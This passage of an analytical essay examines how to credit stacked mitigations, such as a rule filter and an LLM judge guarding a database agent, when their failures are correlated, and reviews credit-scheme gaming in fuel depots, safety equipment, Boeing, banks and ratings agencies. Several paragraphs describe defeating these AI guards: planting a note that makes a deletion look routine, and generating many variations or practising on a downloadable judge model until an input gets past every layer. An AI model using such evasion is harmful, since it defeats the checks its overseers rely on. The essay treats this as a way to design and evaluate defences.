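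SORA's ground risk classes already work largely this way, so several of the objections don't apply to them.

| Objection | Multiplied 1-to-5 ranks without units | Added tenfold classes with units |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic has no defined meaning | Applies | Does not apply |
| Reversing the numbers changes the order | Applies | Does not apply |
| Very different risks share a class | Applies, with no known limit | Applies, up to about a hundredfold for two factors |
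| The greater risk can get the lower score | Applies, with no known limit | Applies, up to about tenfold |
| A small change can move a class | Applies | Applies |
| Raters disagree | Applies | Applies to judgements more than to measurements |

The limits in the right-hand column follow from the width of the classes. If two factors can each vary tenfold within a class, two events with the same total can differ in risk by up to a hundredfold. An event that scores one point less than another can be up to ten times as risky, but a gap of two points always puts the two events in the right order. These limits hold only for classes with upper and lower bounds. SORA's highest population band has no upper bound, although there is a physical limit to how tightly people can crowd together.

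SORA also avoids averages. It sets both the SAIL and a mitigation's robustness by taking the less favourable of two ranks, which ordinal scales allow. But experts still had to judge that ground class 5 and air class c deserve the same SAIL. The objections to unanchored ranks apply to that judgement and to the training and design standards that each SAIL requires.

An LLM judge can earn a point for meeting a standard with units, such as "misses fewer than 1 in 10 dangerous statements on a named test." If it misses 3 in 10 on that test, anyone can see that it doesn't qualify for the point. A rating such as "oversight: 4 out of 5" has no units, so no test result could show that it should have been a 3.

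## What is a stack of mitigations worth when they can fail together?

If the rule filter and the LLM judge tend to miss the same dangerous statements, adding their credits overstates how much they reduce risk together. A short formula gives the size of the error.

### The correlation between two mitigations

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let r be the correlation between the misses. If the filter's misses have no bearing on the judge's, r is 0. If both always miss exactly the same statements, r is 1. The joint miss rate, the share of dangerous statements that get past both, is

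joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two mitigations. The first term is the product that LOPA uses, and the second corrects it for dependence between the mitigations.

When both miss rates are 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With r = 0, 1% of dangerous statements get past both mitigations, so the stack is worth the full two points. With r = 0.43, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.039, or about 4.9%, so the stack is worth only 1.3 points. The second mitigation then catches about half of what the first missed, although it catches 90% when tested alone.

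The same correlation costs more when the mitigations are better.

| Each misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss if r = 0.43 | Points claimed | Points deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 21 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 230 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 6 | 3.4 |

When two mitigations have the same low miss rate, the first term hardly matters, and the second mitigation adds about −log₁₀ r points. At r = 0.43, it adds about 0.37 points, no matter how well it works alone.

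Two mitigations can also overlap completely even when their correlation is modest. If the filter misses 1 in 10 and the judge 1 in 100, r cannot exceed 0.30. At that value, the filter misses everything the judge misses, so adding it to the judge catches nothing more. A reviewer would therefore do better to ask for the joint miss rate than for r.

With three or more mitigations, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three mitigations each miss 1 in 10 dangerous statements and every pair is uncorrelated, so any two together miss 1%. All three together might miss nothing, or they might miss the full 1%, in which case the third adds nothing to the other two. To find out, the company has to run the same dangerous statements through the whole stack and count how many get through.

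### The beta factor

Hardware engineers rarely have enough data to calculate r, so many use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures hit all the redundant components at once, while the rest hit one component at a time. For two identical channels that each have a PFD of p,

joint PFD ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.000081. The channels fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent.

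| Identical channels | All fail if independent | All fail if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

The second channel earns one point instead of two, and the third and fourth earn almost nothing. The combined probability of failure can't fall below the shared part, βp, however many channels the engineers add. When the PFD is low, β and r are nearly equal, so an r of 0.43 would correspond to a β of about 43%.

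Part 6 of IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β. It has 37 questions in eight groups, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. They cover, for example, whether the channels are physically separate, whether they use different technologies, and whether different people maintain them. Favourable answers add to a score that determines β. According to Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, the resulting β is between 0.5% and 5% for controllers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves.

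This is another scoring form, with familiar weaknesses. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no explanation for the value the standard assigns to each answer. Hauge and colleagues note that a real improvement, such as moving two components further apart, may leave β unchanged, because several answers usually have to improve before the score reaches the next step.

The estimates also look too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and suggest values of β from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. For emergency shutdown valves, they raise β from 5% to 12%. If two such valves each had a PFD of 0.01, this change would raise the pair's estimated PFD from about 0.0006, which is in the SIL 3 band, to 0.0013, which is in the SIL 2 band. However, the data are limited, and the number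 of shared failures varied greatly between installations.

Hauge and colleagues explain shared failures by a root cause and a coupling factor. In one example, some emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all got their hydraulic power from one unit. Workers had recently overhauled it, which probably left air in the lines. The air was the root cause, and the shared unit was the coupling factor that spread the problem to several valves. For the database agent, a planted note that makes a deletion look routine could be a root cause, and a model that serves as both judge and monitor would be a coupling factor. The company has little control over what attackers write, but it can use different models as judge and monitor.

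### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Using different programs for the same task may help avoid shared failures. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority result. Engineers have also used pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, for example, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long.

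Advocates of multi-version programming assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th version that had already been through several million tests.

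The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But there were 1,255 tests on which more than one program failed, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Their counts can be converted into credits. An average version failed on about 700 tests in a million. Two versions picked at random both failed on about 13 in a million, compared with the 0.36 expected if failures were independent. The second version was therefore worth about 1.7 points instead of 3.3. It still made joint failure about fifty times rarer than failure of a single version, but multiplying the two failure rates would have underestimated the joint rate by a factor of 36. When failures are this rare, a correlation of only about 0.02 is enough to cause an error of this size.

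About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, always on tests where the first failed too. In an initial analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

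Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one problem. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of professional experience, but the programmer with the most experience of similar systems also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The exact numbers may not carry over to other software, but one experiment is enough to show that separate teams do not guarantee independent failures.

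The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Because a single model's versions all come from the same training, they could well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

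### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two mitigations can fail together without sharing any part or fault, simply because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a model of this. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. If X is an input drawn at random from those the system receives, then

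one program fails: E[θ(X)]

two programs both fail: E[θ(X)²] = E[θ(X)]² + Var[θ(X)]

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance is never negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 in 10 dangerous statements is hard to recognise, for example because it looks like routine cleaning. An LLM judge misses 70% of these hard statements and 1 in 30 of the others, so it misses 10% overall. A second judge has the same miss rates on both kinds of statement, and on any given statement the two err independently. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × (1/30)², or 5% of all dangerous statements, which is almost the same as the earlier result with r = 0.43. Four such judges would miss 2.4%,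 which is worth 1.6 points instead of four. By then nearly all the statements that get through are hard ones, and each extra judge adds only 0.15 points.

These figures assume that any one judge can block a statement. A majority vote of three judges would let through 8.1%, hardly better than a single judge. On the hard statements, a majority is wrong more often than a single judge. Letting any one judge block is safer, but it also stops more harmless statements.

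Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to programs developed by different methods, A and B. Each method then has its own difficulty function:

both fail: E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov[θA(X), θB(X)]

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two different mitigations can therefore miss fewer statements together than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the rule filter also misses 70% of a hard tenth of dangerous statements and 1 in 30 of the rest, but its hard tenth consists of deletions hidden in stored procedures, which the judge rarely misses. The pair would then miss 0.56% of dangerous statements, which is worth 2.3 points.

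This is the best theoretical argument for combining a filter with a judge instead of using two judges, but it doesn't show that any real pair works that well. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diversity makes software more reliable, but no agreement on how much.

*An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, by Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, measures difficulty for conventional programs. Difficulty should be easier to measure for LLM judges, because a company can show the same statements to a dozen models and count how many miss each one.

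### Limits on what an operator may claim

If nobody can measure how dependent the protections are, a regulator can cap the credit for all of them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does this in its guidance for inspectors, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). Under this guidance, operators should generally not claim that common-cause failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000 demands, even for a simple system. The limit may have to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, depending on the system's complexity, its novelty and "the nature of threat". A plant that needs better protection than this should have at least two independent safety measures.

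ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) makes clear that adding more redundant parts does not raise the limit. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) is stricter about software.

| Claim | Best failure rate allowed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One computer-based system without a robust justification | About 3 in 10 | 0.5 |
| Several low-integrity computer-based systems together | About 1 in 10 | 1 |
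| One computer-based safety system with the strongest justification | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| Common-cause failure of a simple system | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

The second row covers stacked credits. ONR worries that an operator could combine several small risk reductions into an inappropriately large one, while shared software faults are hard to find. Under a similar rule, the database agent's narrow permissions, rule filter and LLM judge would together earn one point instead of three, unless the company justified them as rigorously as a safety system.

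Such a cap can be unfair to a stack whose layers really are different, and the numbers are not derived from a formula. ONR describes its limit of 1 in 100,000 as its own judgement. But a cap removes the reward for piling up weak mitigations, and it puts the burden of proof on the operator, who is better placed to run the tests. The principle on common-cause failure in ONR's 2026 consultation draft keeps the reasoning but contains no number, which would leave more room for argument in each case.

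ONR accepts multiplying failure probabilities in cases like the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the reactor protection had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. The justification typically multiplied 1 in 1,000 for the primary system by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one, and it relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR says that whether anyone can multiply the claims for two complex computer-based systems "remains an open question" despite significant research. It therefore expects the second system to be simple hardware when one computer-based system is not enough, although it may accept two diverse computer-based systems after a special review.

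ONR also wants operators to look for what their systems share, such as a power supply, a location, an operating principle or a maintenance crew. Where reasonably practicable, operators should not buy parts for diverse systems from the same subcontractor. Similarly, a company that buys two action gates from different vendors could check whether both run on the same model.

### Why testing cannot settle very high claims

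ONR highly recommends statistical testing, in which engineers run a system on randomly chosen demands that resemble those in real use. Engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. A failure rate 1,000 times lower takes 1,000 times as many tests, so showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10 million would take about 46 million.

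In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot show that software on which lives depend meets its required failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. Even with a thousand copies running at once, this would take more than 300 years.

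Multiplying the failure rates of two programs doesn't reduce the testing needed to show that the pair is reliable, because engineers must also show that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails on 1 demand in 10,000, a rate engineers can test in 46,000 runs per program. If the failures are independent, both programs fail together on 1 demand in 100 million. The only direct way to show independence is to check that joint failures are that rare, which takes hundreds of millions of tests, as many as testing the pair as a single system. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to take it for granted. Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish very high software reliability.

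Smaller claims are easier to test. To support two points for the filter and the judge together, the database company needs only the 300 or so statements it would use to test a single judge, as long as none gets past both. Four points for the whole stack would take about 30,000 statements, which the filter and the judge could check overnight but the engineer who has to approve them could not.

### An attacker who looks for the shared weakness

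All these calculations depend on the mix of inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* defines this mix as a probability distribution over demands and notes that it may vary between user environments. An attacker can choose the mix. In the earlier example, one who sends only hard statements gets 70% of them past one judge and 24% past all four. The four judges would then be worth 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 on the ordinary mix and four if their credits were added.

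An attacker can also keep trying. If 1 attempt in 100 gets past the filter and the judge, a program that generates variations will get through after about 100 attempts on average, unless someone notices the blocked attempts and cuts off its access. If the judge runs on a model that anyone can download, the attacker can practise on a private copy first.

The share of random test cases that a stack misses is therefore a poor measure of its value against attackers. A better measure would be how much time and money a skilled team needs to find an input that gets past every layer. Combining different kinds of mitigation still helps because fewer inputs get past all of them, but one such input may be enough for an attacker.

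Narrow permissions are less vulnerable to this kind of search. If an account doesn't have permission to drop a table, the database rejects the command however the attacker words it. The attacker then has to find another route, such as a stray access token.

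## How have credit schemes been gamed in other industries?

Operators who fill in the scoring form, like attackers, have a reason to look for weaknesses in a stack of mitigations, because a lower risk class saves them money. Gaming a credit scheme means knowingly claiming credit for a reduction in risk that isn't there. An honest mistake or a hopeful guess can produce the same score, so an undeserved credit doesn't prove that anyone cheated. JARUS warns that drone operators could game the scoring by stretching their flight areas over farmland, but its warning documents no case of this. There is more evidence from fuel depots, makers of safety equipment, Boeing, banks and rating agencies, although the strength of the evidence of intent varies a great deal.

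### Counting one safeguard several times

After the Buncefield explosion, British regulators asked depots that store petrol in bulk to use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how dependable their overfill protection had to be. A depot with enough credit for its existing layers of protection would not need a new automatic shut-off. The operators or their consultants chose the figures used in the analysis.

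*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies, seven in detail, for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Many studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. One company listed a failure of the tank gauge as a trigger, then took credit for alarms that depended on the same gauge. It also multiplied the risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these two credits cut the estimated risk tenfold, or by one point, and the reviewers would have removed both.

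Another company took credit for equipment it didn't have. An operator walked round the site every two hours, which left a 75% chance that nobody would notice a leak within half an hour. The company entered 1.9% instead, because it "might" install two leak detectors. The difference is worth about 1.6 points.

A third company made its triggers look rare by splitting them into small steps. It received 14 shiploads of ethanol a year and assumed that a ship carrying too much could start an overfill only if the ship's documents were wrong (1 in 1,000), an outside inspector missed the error (1 in 1,000) and the tank operator also missed it (1 in 10). Multiplied together, these figures imply one such trigger in about 700,000 years. The company may also have counted the operator's monitoring a second time, as a protection layer. It concluded that its existing protection was sufficient, but the reviewers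 thought the trigger frequencies were too low.

Across the 15 studies, the total frequency of triggers ranged from once in about 4,000 years to 12 times a year, a 50,000-fold difference. Part of the gap arose because some companies counted an operator's checks in the trigger and others counted them as a layer of protection. The depot with the highest figure also had 192 deliveries a year, but the number of deliveries explains only a factor of 14. Only one study tested how much its result would change if an input was wrong.

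None of this proves manipulation. Chambers and colleagues took the studies at face value and accused nobody of cheating. They found a few figures that were too cautious, and 11 of the 15 studies recommended new or better protection, which a company would not want from a study designed to save money. Carelessness and optimism explain most of the errors at least as well as manipulation does. But an undeserved point matters just as much when it comes from carelessness, and most of the errors lowered the apparent risk.

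The problem continued after a joint group of regulators and companies published detailed instructions for LOPA in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* in December 2009. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) described a second round of studies. In one, a first operator read the tank gauge and a second checked the reading by dipping the tank. The study gave each an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied them to get one in a million. HSE's specialists considered even 1 in 1,000 very low, and two people who work together at the same site tend to make related mistakes. Other studies used data on blowouts at offshore platforms to estimate the chance that a vapour cloud would ignite. One engineer said that his company recorded the error rates it used, but he did not know where they came from, only that the company had always used them.

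Under the new guidance, a cross-check earns credit only if a written procedure requires it and it is independent, effective and recorded. Even then, a second check may add little or nothing. The regulators also proposed a minimum that no calculation could lower. *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008), a draft standard from the COMAH Competent Authority, which oversees major-hazard sites in Britain, called for an overfill system of at least safety integrity level (SIL) 1, separate from the tank gauge. It had to be fully automatic, so that human error could not defeat several layers of protection at once. Existing depots would have until the end of 2011 to comply, unless a fast-closing valve would cause a dangerous pressure surge in the pipeline.

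### Adding failures that do no harm

Makers of safety equipment could improve a score without touching the part that mattered. IEC 61508 requires redundancy as well as a low PFD, but it relaxes the redundancy requirement for components with a high safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of failures that are either safe or caught by the component's own diagnostics:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

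Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test or accident. For complex components, such as a sensor with its own processor, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, give these limits:

| Safe failure fraction | Highest level for a single component | Highest level if one of two may fail |
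|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to under 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to under 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

In one example, a smart sensor has an SFF of 85%, so a plant that needs SIL 2 must install at least two. At 90%, one would be enough. This gives the manufacturer a strong commercial reason to get the SFF up to 90%.

Under the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, any failure that wasn't dangerous counted as safe. Suppose the 85% sensor fails 100 times per billion hours, and 15 of those failures are dangerous and undetected. The manufacturer then adds a display that the safety function doesn't need, and the display fails 50 times per billion hours. The SFF rises to 135 out of 150, or 90%, and the sensor qualifies for SIL 2 on its own, so the plant no longer needs a second sensor. The product now breaks more often and still has 15 undetected dangerous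 failures per billion hours.

Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, pointed out this loophole and assumed that the standard's writers had not intended it. In Safety Solutions' *Q&A with functional safety expert*, one specialist praised the next edition for better protection against "statistical abuses", which suggests that people in the industry were worried. Lundteigen and Rausand did not report that any manufacturer had used the loophole, and the specialist named none, so its deliberate use remains unproven.

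In the 2010 edition, a failure counts as safe only if it puts the system into a safe state or makes that more likely. The formula no longer counts failures that have no effect on the safety function or failures of parts that play no role in it. *50% Safe*, from the engineering blog of the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the example of a chip with 100 failures per billion hours, of which 50 have no effect, 25 are safe, and 25 are dangerous and undetected. Its SFF was 75% under the old rules and is 50% under the new ones. Under the limits above, a complex component with those figures would have been allowed on its own at SIL 1 before the change, but would not be allowed on its own at any level after it.

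The new definition still has other oddities. A component that often shuts the plant down for no reason still gets a high SFF, although needless shutdowns cause wear and lead operators to distrust the alarm. A real improvement can also lower the score. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* describes a chip that fails dangerously if its single ground pin loses contact. Adding a second pin makes the chip safer, because both would have to fail. But on one reading of the definitions, it also doubles the number of undetectable dangerous failures, which lowers the SFF.

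In 2006, Lundteigen and Rausand proposed replacing the safe failure fraction (SFF) with a measure that counts only the dangerous failures caught by diagnostics, so that every added harmless failure lowers the score. In *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009), they considered the SFF unnecessary. The standards have partly followed them. Since 2010, manufacturers with enough field data have been able to take a compliance route that does not use the SFF, and the process industry's standard dropped the term in 2016, according to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*. But the draft third edition of IEC 61508's hardware part, which the IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, still contains an annex for calculating the SFF.

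Any score that is a share of a total has this weakness. A vendor could report that its LLM judge classifies 99.9% of statements correctly, and could raise that figure by adding harmless statements to the test. The judge would still miss as many dangerous statements as before.

### Crediting a reaction nobody had tested

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots were the safeguard that received undeserved credit. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the air. In both accidents the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

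US aviation rules set a tolerable frequency for each failure according to how bad its effects would be. The Federal Aviation Administration allows a "major" failure condition no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one no more than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. Each step up in severity makes the requirement a hundred times stricter, which is two points on the scale used for mitigation credits. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition.

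Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 report that this assumption, together with an incomplete review of cockpit alerts, had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. A higher class would have required Boeing to spend more on a more dependable design, and possibly on pilot training.

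The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause it. In the accidents, the same fault also shook the control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to decide which problem to deal with first, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed. A different crew had met the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The assumed reaction was therefore possible, but nobody had shown that pilots would react that way dependably enough to justify a lower hazard class.

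The FAA was poorly placed to challenge the assumption because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, found that the FAA had too little awareness of how MCAS worked and only limited involvement in assessing it. It also found that Boeing staff who did certification work faced "undue pressures", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

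There is also evidence of deception, but it concerns pilot training rather than the hazard class. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. They had concealed that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him. Neither the agreement nor the accident reports show that anyone chose the assumption about pilots' reactions to get a lower hazard class. FAA guidance had allowed such assumptions without clear directions for testing them.

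The FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft (2021) lists both the single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues. The new version compares two sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, so it relies less on the pilots. The NTSB also made seven recommendations, including testing assumed pilot reactions against all the alerts that a failure can set off at once.

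### Choosing the model that lowers the score

A bank's risk score determines how much capital, or shareholders' money, it must have to cover losses. Each loan gets a risk weight, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. A €100 million loan requires €8 million of capital at a weight of 100%, and €4 million at 50%. Shareholders usually prefer the lower requirement, because the bank can then lend more with the same capital.

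Under Basel II, an international agreement from 2004, banks could calculate the weights with their own models instead of using fixed ones if their supervisors gave permission. The main input is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Under the Basel formula's standard assumptions, reporting 0.5% instead of 1% for an ordinary company loan lowers the weight from about 92% to about 70%. The capital requirement for €100 million of these loans then falls from €7.4 million to €5.6 million. Nobody can observe one borrower's probability of default, and a supervisor may need years of data to show that a bank's estimates were too low.

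*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) tested German banks' estimates of loan default rates. The banks began to use their own models in 2007 and moved their loans over in stages, so the same bank could have some loans under its models and others under fixed risk weights. The paper could therefore compare the two groups under the same economic conditions. For loans under the models, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. These loans defaulted more often and caused greater losses than those under fixed weights, yet they carried lower risk weights.

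A financial crisis doesn't easily explain why the loans with the lower weights did worse than the rest, although it does make even honest estimates look too low, because they are supposed to reflect an average year. Stronger evidence comes from interest rates. Banks charged more for loans under the models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they had told their supervisors. In the 2022 version of the paper, banks with more to gain also under-reported more.

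Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, found a similar pattern in 115 banks from 21 countries. Once supervisors had approved a bank's models, its average risk weight fell, and changes in its mix of assets did not fully explain the drop. The fall was larger at banks that were short of capital, and in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers or oversaw many banks with approved models. Better measurement could honestly lower some weights, but its effect should not depend on how much a bank needs capital.

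Together, the two papers indicate that under-reporting by some banks was much more likely deliberate than accidental, though neither shows a particular banker lowering a particular estimate. This evidence is stronger than any from the fuel depots.

The Basel Committee, which writes these rules for central banks and supervisors, responded in December 2017 with an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted total from falling below 72.5% of what the fixed weights would give. If the fixed weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital from €4.4 billion to €5.8 billion. In the EU, the floor started at 50% in 2025 and reaches 72.5% in 2030.

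The floor limits how much capital any model can save a bank. Expressed as a mitigation credit, the limit is 0.14 points. But the floor treats a bank with safe loans like one that has manipulated its estimates. The bank with safe loans might then make riskier ones, since it must hold the capital anyway. The floor also depends on the fixed weights, which are crude, and a bank can still under-report risk until it reaches 72.5%.

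### Assuming that mortgages default separately

Before 2008, rating agencies gave their highest grade, AAA, to securities that were safe only if large numbers of mortgages did not fail together. Banks pooled the mortgages and sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses reached the senior tranche only after the junior tranches had lost everything, and the rating agency decided how much that protection was worth.

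Suppose a pool contains 100 equal mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If the defaults are independent, this happens about once in 27,000 pools. Now suppose house prices have a 1 in 10 chance of slumping, and each mortgage's chance of default is 32% in a slump and 2% otherwise. The average is still 5%, and the correlation between any two mortgages is only 0.17. But about 32 mortgages default in a slump, so the senior tranche loses money about once in 10 pools, and its protection is worth one point instead of 4.4.

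Banks often repeated the process by collecting lower-rated tranches from many pools into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and dividing it into new securities, most of which again received an AAA rating. The tranches inside a CDO were even more likely to fail together than individual mortgages, since a nationwide slump would hit all of them.

The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings and could take their business to a competing agency. A larger AAA tranche meant more profit for the bank, and many investors could or would buy only AAA securities. The correlation was hard to estimate because the data came largely from years when house prices rose across most of the United States.

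Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides evidence that forecasting error does not fully explain such failures. Among the 916 CDOs it examined, a leading agency had frequently made AAA tranches larger than its own main model supported. The adjustments were largest where the model had given the smallest AAA share, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

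Standard & Poor's acknowledged in a 2015 settlement that business concerns had affected its decisions about its rating models. It paid $1.375 billion but did not admit to breaking the law. The low correlation may have begun as an honest mistake, but at least one agency had commercial reasons to be slow in correcting its models.

Regulators then reduced the credit and made sellers keep some of the risk. In 2009 the Basel Committee doubled the fixed risk weight for top-rated securities built from other securitised tranches, from 20% to 40%, so a high rating saved banks less capital. The US and the EU also began to require sellers to keep at least 5% of the risk in most of these deals. Sellers therefore lose money when their estimates are wrong, although 5% may be too little to change the behaviour of a bank that earns its fees upfront.

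### What made undeserved credit easy to claim

In all five cases, the people who would benefit from a good score either calculated it themselves or paid those who did. AviationPros wrote in *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* that Boeing was "effectively auditing its own design". Self-scoring is hard to avoid because the operator usually knows the system best, so someone else needs the knowledge, time and authority to reject the score. Mariathasan and Merrouche's results support this, since reported risk fell furthest where supervisors were weak or overstretched.

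Steep thresholds increase the reward for a small exaggeration. A component with an SFF of 89% needs a redundant second component to reach SIL 2, but one with an SFF of 90% does not. If Boeing could classify a failure as major instead of hazardous, the failure was allowed to happen a hundred times as often. Gaming also happens without thresholds. The German banks under-reported probabilities even though the Basel formula has no steps and each small reduction saves only a little capital. A smoother scale would remove the extra reward for exaggerating near a threshold, but not the general incentive to exaggerate.

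The third condition is an input that outsiders cannot readily observe, such as an operator's error rate, a pilot's reaction to several alarms at once, or the correlation between mortgages in a slump that hasn't happened yet. No inspection could have revealed that correlation. Some of the fuel depots' errors were easy to find, but someone had to follow the cables to learn that two layers used the same sensor, and visit the tank to see that the leak detectors weren't there.

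An exaggerated figure is easier to catch when the operator has to produce a second one for another purpose. A German bank that told its supervisor a loan was safe still had to charge enough interest to cover the real risk, so the interest rate served as a second figure. Rating agencies had no second figure because they didn't lend the money.

### When credit schemes improved practice

The fuel depots also provide evidence in favour of credit schemes. When their operators carried out the first LOPA studies, 11 of the 15 relied on two alarms, both of which required a person to respond and stop the flow. None of the studies claimed that the existing overfill system complied with IEC 61511. Eleven studies recommended a SIL-rated system, typically one that closes the inlet valve automatically. Chambers and colleagues thought this was the right position, given the flaws in the calculations. They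 did not check how many depots installed the systems, but HSE staff told them that a number of companies planned to.

The quality of the evidence also improved. In 2006, most studies supported a figure by citing a single source, and few explained why it suited the site. By 2011, Chambers and Pearson saw more supporting evidence and hoped the new guidance was responsible, but the quality of the evidence still varied widely. A scheme that rewards evidence can lead people to collect it if someone reads what they submit.

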